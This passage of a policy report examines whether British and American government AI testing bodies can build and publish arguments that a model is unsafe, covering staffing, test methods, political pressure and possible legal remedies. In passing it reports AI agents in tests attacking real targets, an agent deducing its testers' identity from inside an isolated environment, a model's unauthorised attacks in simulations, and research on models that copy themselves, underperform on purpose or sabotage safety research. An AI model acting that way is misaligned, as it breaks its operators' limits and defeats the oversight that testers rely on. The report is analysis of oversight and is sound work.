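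In October 2026, the institute published a biology study that a critic could use almost directly. Some developers of open-weight protein models leave dangerous material out of the training data. The institute found that this filtering works, but that fine-tuning may undo it. So a developer can't rely on filtering alone to argue that a model will stay harmless after strangers download and retrain it.

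The British government is also setting up a biosecurity lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, LBC reports. The lab could give the institute more biologists to consult, but they might hesitate to criticise the models of two companies that paid for much of their lab.

The institute's statisticians have published a method called HiBayES, which accounts for grouping in test results, as in the earlier example of 300 attacks that are really 10 ideas with 30 variations each. They have also published a way to check the AI models that testers use to grade other models' answers.

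The institutes have less experience of writing the argument. The British institute's staff know how to structure one, because they have published a template and helped write the example safety case for safeguards. But both were about imaginary developers, and the institute's blog last announced a paper on safety cases in May 2025. The American centre does not appear to have published anything similar.

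Neither institute has said much in public about whether developers' replies are correct. The British institute publicly followed up its own August incident, and it could do the same for the GPT-6.2 Astra result. OpenAI replied that the released version has stricter safeguards, so the obvious next step is to rerun the test on that version. The computing would cost about $50 if the price per attempt is similar, and a red team would also need time to try to get past the safeguards.

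### How long do testers get?

Neither government routinely publishes how long its tests last. According to Hansard, the AI minister was asked in January 2026 which companies had shared models before release, and answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. The known dates give only rough limits on the length of the tests.

| Model | What the dates show |
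|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | British results came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, but testing may have begun earlier |
| Kimi K3 | The joint results came out seven days after Moonshot put the model on sale, so testing took at most a week unless Moonshot gave early access |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The British institute tested an early version before release and published about two weeks after it |

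Five people would need two and a half weeks to do the 500-hour repeat test. They could finish within the 30 days that the American executive order envisages if the developer repaired the fault quickly, but they could not finish within a week.

Companies may also release several models at once. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. On 22 September it released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. GPT-6 Astra came out at around the same time, making five models from two companies in about three weeks. If each counter-case took 27 person-weeks, five would occupy 45 people for those three weeks. That is nearly half of the British institute's technical staff and probably more people than the American centre employs.

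This overstates the problem, because models from the same family can share tests and much of an argument, and nobody needs a counter-case against every model. Still, an institute that tries to cover every release will tend to run the same quick tests on each. It will produce many findings, but its staff will rarely have the weeks they need to turn one into an argument.

The British institute was also short of capacity that month. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents attacked real targets in August, and it put several teams on security work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it could resume most testing. So even if Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, the institute could not have run its riskiest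 cyber tests on it straight away.

Some of the extra work will continue. The institute now restricts agents' internet access more tightly and monitors these tests as they run. It had some warning that its test environment revealed too much. In April it reported that an agent called OpenClaw, running in an isolated environment, had worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

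### When test methods differ

Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained that the British and American bodies lack common standards for testing models. Some critics go further and argue that such tests can't establish whether a model is safe or unsafe.

In the British institute's study of token budgets, success rates on software tasks rose by about 25% when testers allowed ten million tokens instead of one million. Two institutes could set the same tasks, choose different budgets and publish conflicting scores without either making a mistake.

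The institutes may also measure different things. The American centre estimated, from tests of several kinds of ability, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The British institute tested only cyber tasks and put it four to seven months behind. Both may therefore be right, but anyone arguing about the model can quote whichever figure suits them.

The objection is much weaker when testers have found a way around a model's safeguards. If they can repeatedly get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot, it hardly matters that another institute would have tried a different attack. Common methods matter more when a critic claims that one model is worse than another or that a model has crossed a developer's threshold. To support a claim about a threshold, the critic can run both the developer's own test and a better one, and publish both results.

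Agents are harder to test consistently because they can reach the right result in a bad way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the correct flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way. Someone has to examine the steps, and there is still no standard way to do this.

The British institute's main contribution here is free software. In 2024 it released Inspect, a program for running tests on language models, and it later added dozens of ready-made tests. Another laboratory can use the same code and settings to check a result. Transect, released in autumn 2026, helps testers follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the record. A developer who disputes a result can then point to a particular setting or step. But the most dangerous tests have to stay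 private, and testers who share software may still use different token budgets.

Governments also compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2025 the British institute reported on a joint international exercise in testing AI agents, which covered fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. When the network met in Seoul a year later, its members were still working out what good practice is.

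Joint testing of a particular model addresses the developers' complaint more directly. The British institute and the American centre published one set of results for Kimi K3, so Moonshot couldn't use one government's method to challenge the other's. The two bodies had done the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, but they do not appear to have published a joint evaluation of an American model since.

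If every government used the same test, developers could train their models to do well on it, and a flaw in it would mislead them all at once. Two institutes also have better evidence of a danger when they find it by different methods than when they run identical code.

### Sharing the work

Smaller institutes can't copy the British one, but they could divide the work. Britain agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's new institute, and issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also offered other countries the use of the British institute's expertise (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*).

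The main difficulty is access. When OpenAI lets the British institute test a model, it hasn't agreed to let Australia test it too. Open-weight models don't have this problem. Japanese testers could check whether GLM-5.2's safeguards hold in Japanese while British ones test its hacking skills and a third institute studies how criminals might use it. Together they might build a counter-case that none of them would have the resources to build alone.

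Institutes already pay outsiders or work with them on some projects. The British institute studied token budgets with Irregular, a security company. It paid Epoch AI, a research group, to ask AI researchers about automating their own work, and it has offered bounties for new tests. The American centre developed its chemistry test with Scale AI. But no institute appears to have commissioned an argument that a named model is unsafe.

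An institute could commission that part fairly easily when the evidence is already public. The writers would need the developer's published claims and the institute's results, but they wouldn't need secret knowledge of weapons or much computing power. In 2024 the British institute offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI's wider effects on society. A grant for the full amount would more than cover the £120,000 counter-case.

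The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, so a firm that hopes for OpenAI's next contract is a poor choice to write the case that OpenAI's model is unsafe. Safety engineers at a university with no such contracts would be a better choice. They might know less about language models, but the institute's own testers could correct their mistakes.

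## Can a body that answers to politicians publish an unwelcome finding?

Even if an institute has enough staff, or enough money to hire outside writers, its government might not want the argument published. Politicians can influence a government tester through its remit, its appointments, its budget, the officials it reports to and its permission to publish. Between June 2025 and November 2026 the Trump administration used most of these on the American centre. British ministers have interfered less in public, but they have had less reason to object to what their institute found.

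### Remit

The British institute started with a broad remit. In November 2023 the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

Peter Kyle narrowed the institute's focus to security risks when he renamed it in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name described this focus better and matched what the public expected of the institute. He left bias and freedom of speech to other programmes in his department, added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also said the institute's work "won't change", according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and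 deliver Plan for Change*.

He was mostly right. The AI Security Institute later published a test of whether models can copy themselves, methods for detecting models that do badly on purpose, and a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. All three concern loss of control, which a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded. In September 2025 it even published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters.

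Bias is the subject Kyle clearly ruled out, though the institute's blog appears to list no study devoted to bias from before the renaming. The change would matter if staff found, for example, that a model for sorting job applications discriminated against women, because they would now struggle to justify spending months building a counter-case.

Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, warned that the government institute might use "the banner of security" to give models superficial scrutiny and clear them before they were ready. The government institute's later reports don't support this concern, since its red team broke the safeguards of every system it tested.

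The American renaming in June 2025 was more openly political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the new name as a break with the Biden administration, whereas Kyle had presented his as a better description of existing work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also gave the centre new work on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

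The old institute was supposed to develop the science of AI safety with academics and civil society. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, points out that the new one is instead industry's main contact in government. But she traces the shift to the Biden years, when a planned working group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

The Trump administration kept some focus on bias. Wired reported early in 2025 that the institute's staff had instructions to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The centre's later tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives fit that instruction. Discrimination, which had worried civil society groups, is not among the centre's new tasks.

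The centre's main testing changed much less. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (May 2026), it was still largely testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, as it had before. The instruction to focus on "demonstrable" risks may still discourage some work, such as research on whether a future model will escape human control, because that is harder to demonstrate than a model's ability to write working attacks on software.

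The centre's stated priorities could also discourage criticism of American models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: adoption of AI across the American economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment of American AI, and protection of American AI from adversaries. A case that an American model is unsafe would serve secure deployment but make adoption harder, both at home and abroad. An ambitious employee could see from the list that other work was safer for their career, without a manager having to forbid such a project.

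The second American renaming, in autumn 2026, seems to have changed none of the centre's tasks. NIST's list of the centre's duties is the earlier one with "SI" in place of "AI". In his order, President Trump said that "Super Intelligence" better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", Tom's Hardware reported. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

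The president now chooses some of the vocabulary of technical reports. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, so a reader could mistake a warning about an "SI system" on sale today for speculation about the distant future.

### Appointments

Collin Burns lasted four days as the centre's director in April 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Tom's Hardware. The administration was in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons.

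There is a reasonable argument for keeping a recent Anthropic employee from judging Anthropic's models, but the government could have had someone else sign off on those tests. It presumably also knew about his previous job when it hired him.

Burns had no time to publish anything, so the White House can't have removed him over a finding. His removal affects later findings indirectly, because his successors know they can lose the job over a connection with a company that is out of favour. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for one of a handful of developers. Political pressure can also produce an unfair case that a model is unsafe, as well as suppress a fair one, since a nervous director might be too harsh on Anthropic and too gentle on its rivals.

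Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Department of Energy's science office in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men, but also wrote that Fall resigned. There is good evidence that the White House forced out Burns but little that it forced out Fall.

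Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration had lost three heads of AI testing in about a year. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also heads NIST. Even if he is sympathetic, running both bodies leaves him little time to defend a controversial report, which could put the whole of NIST's budget at risk.

British appointments raise a different concern, because technical staff and political advisers overlap. In May 2026 The New York Times described Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the Prime Minister, then Keir Starmer. Someone in both jobs can quickly tell the Prime Minister about a worrying result. But that person may also know which results would embarrass him, and would need unusual discipline to ignore that when deciding what to test or publish.

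### Budget

The evidence of pressure through budgets is the weakest. Neither government appears to have cut its institute's funding, or threatened to, because of a finding.

The American centre is still the more exposed of the two. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, on top of its regular $10 million. That gives it about $15 million this year, a third of it temporary. Britain has published spending plans for its institute up to 2029/30, so a sudden cut made as punishment would be easier to notice, though a later government could change the plans.

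Politicians can also steer an institute by earmarking extra money, as the British government did when it set aside the latest increase for standards.

OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, is one of the centre's most active supporters in Washington. In June 2026 it called for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may be sincere, since companies benefit from competent testers. But a director who needs OpenAI's help to get money from Congress has another reason to hesitate before publishing a case against its latest model.

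### Who the testers report to

The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has gradually taken over some of its supervision. According to a report in The Information that CNA summarised in October, Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

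In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry, according to the AP story on ABC News.

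An official who informally asks for a paragraph to be softened may leave no record of the request, and can later deny having given an order. When a draft goes through a formal chain of command, there is usually a record of who changed it.

Other people quoted in the same story think that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this view. The government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month, and the centre seems to have tested one of them only days before the model went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision to restrict the models, and Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on it. Testers closer to those advisers might at least have got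 them to read the results.

The British case also supports keeping an institute close to political leaders. Britain's institute has worked near the Prime Minister for some time, through Leung and others, and in Transformer's view it has more influence across government than the American centre does. It has also continued to publish, so a short reporting line to politicians doesn't necessarily stop testers from releasing their findings.

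Who supervises the staff probably matters more. Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing before the administration planned to move the centre's officials under him. His office also asked American developers to keep new models from British testers until American authorities had finished with them. Staff who report to him may well get their findings into important meetings, but the public is unlikely to hear about those findings.

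### The halt in American publication

The Wall Street Journal revealed the halt in June 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times also published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop issuing model assessments while the administration carried out the president's new executive order on AI security. White House officials also had the centre take down an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models internally.

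A short pause might have been reasonable, because officials could have worried that the centre's reports would reveal too much about the order's classified cyber tests. But the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3, also Chinese, six days later, and both dealt with cyber abilities. Either someone lifted the halt in July, or it had exceptions.

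The stated reason also fits badly with what happened next. The administration finished its testing framework by the beginning of August, so publication should have become easier. But the centre seems to have published no evaluations after July, and by November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Fall's departure on 20 July may have contributed, since an acting director might not want to approve anything risky.

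The Wall Street Journal's account suggests a struggle over control within the administration rather than an effort to protect American companies. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to play a larger part in testing, and some other officials resented their influence. OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve the centre's power, which suggests that the company didn't ask for the halt, though it may not welcome harsh public reports on its own models.

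Khanna's letter contains more evidence that the motive was not simply to protect industry. He complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship. Those results had been useful to the administration, and its AI Action Plan called for them. An official who only wanted to hide American faults would have kept publishing them.

Secrecy can keep the case that a model is unsafe from being published, even if nobody is trying to protect the developer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He said decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye" (ABC News). Under the approach he describes, officials might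 use a strong argument against a model in private and still refuse to publish that argument.

### Questions from Congress

The first objection from Congress came from Senator Budd, a member of the president's party. On 26 June he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre's research be published "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and the industry. In early August five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Ten days later Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the removal of the documents on testing agreements and the blocking of reports.

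Members of the minority party can request information by letter, but they can't force an agency to answer. In October Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had "not even formally replied" to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She had not received a single document that answered them, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covers the whole department, so it doesn't show that the department is especially secretive about AI.

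From January the Democrats will control the House and its committees, which can subpoena documents. Those documents could show whether staff had drafted reports on American models and, if so, who stopped them.

Going to court has not been much faster. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the government's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in November, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

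### A warning that suited the Prime Minister

Prime Minister Andy Burnham helped publicise the British institute's most dramatic publication. Its directors warned him in a letter, sent on the last weekend of November 2026, that AI might advance faster than people can control it. On the Monday, Burnham read passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and had the institute publish the letter that afternoon.

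According to 10 Downing Street, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of Britain's agenda when it leads the G20 in 2027. He hoped the group would agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The letter gave him expert support for these plans on the day he announced them.

Burnham gave MPs a fair account of the directors' doubts. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he read out that they were "highly uncertain", both about their conclusion and about whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. His office's announcement was less careful. It kept several uses of "could" but left out "highly uncertain" and quoted Burnham saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought the institute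 was more confident than it was.

DSIT had done something similar, in the opposite direction, with the institute's trends report a year earlier. In its announcement, the department admitted that every tested system could still be bypassed, but ended the same sentence with "huge strides are being made". The department hid nothing, and safeguards had improved. But a minister who can write the press release can influence how a finding is received without censoring the report.

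The letter of November 2026 is poor evidence that the institute is independent, because an obedient institute that knew what the Prime Minister wanted to announce would have sent the same letter as an independent one that believed the warning. There is no sign that the directors invented or exaggerated anything to please Burnham. They may have persuaded him rather than followed him, but the public record doesn't show which.

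The same letter would have been much better evidence if the American centre had published it. In September, according to WSOC-TV, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By warning that existing safety techniques were inadequate, the centre would have contradicted the president it serves.

### Has the British institute ever defied its government?

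No British finding is publicly known to have been published against ministers' wishes. Two publications in 2026 come fairly close, because ministers had reasons not to want them published.

One example is the institute's August report that AI agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. The report embarrassed the institute and the government that ran it, shortly before a dispute in which Britain presented the institute as a world leader. Its publication suggests that the institute cared about more than its reputation, though early disclosure may also have been prudent because the victims might have made the incident public anyway.

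The other is the September report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. The institute published it four days after the White House's request to developers became public. Ministers spent the following weeks trying to restore access, and criticism of OpenAI can't have helped those talks. Still, nobody has reported that a minister asked the institute to wait.

A harder test would be a finding that threatened one of the government's own deals. On the day it renamed the institute, DSIT announced an agreement with Anthropic intended to help the economy grow. In a hypothetical case, a department puts a company's AI agent to work in benefits offices, and the institute then finds that a claimant could hijack the agent with an email. That finding would embarrass both the minister who bought the system and the company that sold it. Khlaaf's demand that safety evaluation be "insulated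 from industry partnerships" applies directly here.

British ministers would have some trouble suppressing a finding completely, because the developer usually knows about it too. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the American centre found. British findings can therefore be published without relying on a minister, but only when the developer is willing to publish them. In the benefits example, both sides would have reasons to keep quiet.

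### What would protect an unwelcome finding?

The American proposals mostly concern the centre's legal status and funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would establish the centre in law, double its regular funding and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would also authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors.

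Transformer argues that establishing the centre in law would help insulate it from political influence. This would make the centre harder to abolish, which is worthwhile. In 2026, however, the White House left the centre in place but removed a director, stopped reports and began supervising staff. A law that only listed the centre's duties and budget would have allowed all three.

A fixed term would protect a director from what happened to Burns only if a rule limited dismissal to serious misconduct or incapacity, and courts were willing to enforce it against a president. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes American employment figures, has a four-year term. Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, less than halfway through her term and hours after the bureau released weak figures.

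Although the commissioner's term did not protect her from being removed, the bureau still published the weak figures. It announces its publication dates in advance, and the president learned of the figures too late to stop their release.

The most promising remedy is therefore a statutory duty to publish. A law could require an institute to publish each completed evaluation of a released model within, say, 60 days, leaving out working attacks and classified details. The current American instruction is much looser. The AI Action Plan calls on the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", which lets officials decide not to publish.

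Any such duty would need an exception for national security, and an official like Cairncross would certainly use it. The institute should therefore also keep a public register listing each model tested, the dates of the test, and who decided to withhold the results. If the American centre had kept one, the public would know what most of its first 40 evaluations were about. Developers might refuse voluntary tests that they knew would end in publication, so the duty would work best alongside a legal right of access.

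Multi-year funding is useful but would have prevented none of the events of 2026. Reporting to the legislature could do more, if it came with real powers. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines government spending, is one example. Its head serves a single ten-year term, can demand documents from departments, and reports to Parliament. Only a vote of both Houses can remove him.

Intelligence agencies might share less with an AI institute that had the same status, and the institute would no longer have a chief technology officer who advises the Prime Minister. If most of an institute's value comes from getting faults fixed quietly, these losses could outweigh the benefits of that status.

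| Remedy | Would it have helped in 2026? | Current proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A place in law | Not much, because nobody tried to abolish the centre | Both American bills |
| Fixed term for the director | Perhaps for Burns, if courts enforced it | None apparent |
| Duty to publish | Probably, though officials could have claimed a security exception | None apparent |
| Multi-year funding | No | Britain already plans several years ahead; the American bills raise the authorised amount |
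| Reporting to the legislature | Only with a power to compel answers | None apparent |

British ministers could adopt the most useful of these without a new law. They already accept similar limits on official statistics, which departments release on dates announced in advance and ministers can see no more than 24 hours early. The Prime Minister could promise in a published letter that the institute's directors alone will decide what to publish about a model, and that ministers will get a day's notice and no chance to edit. A later government could break that promise, but would have to do so publicly.
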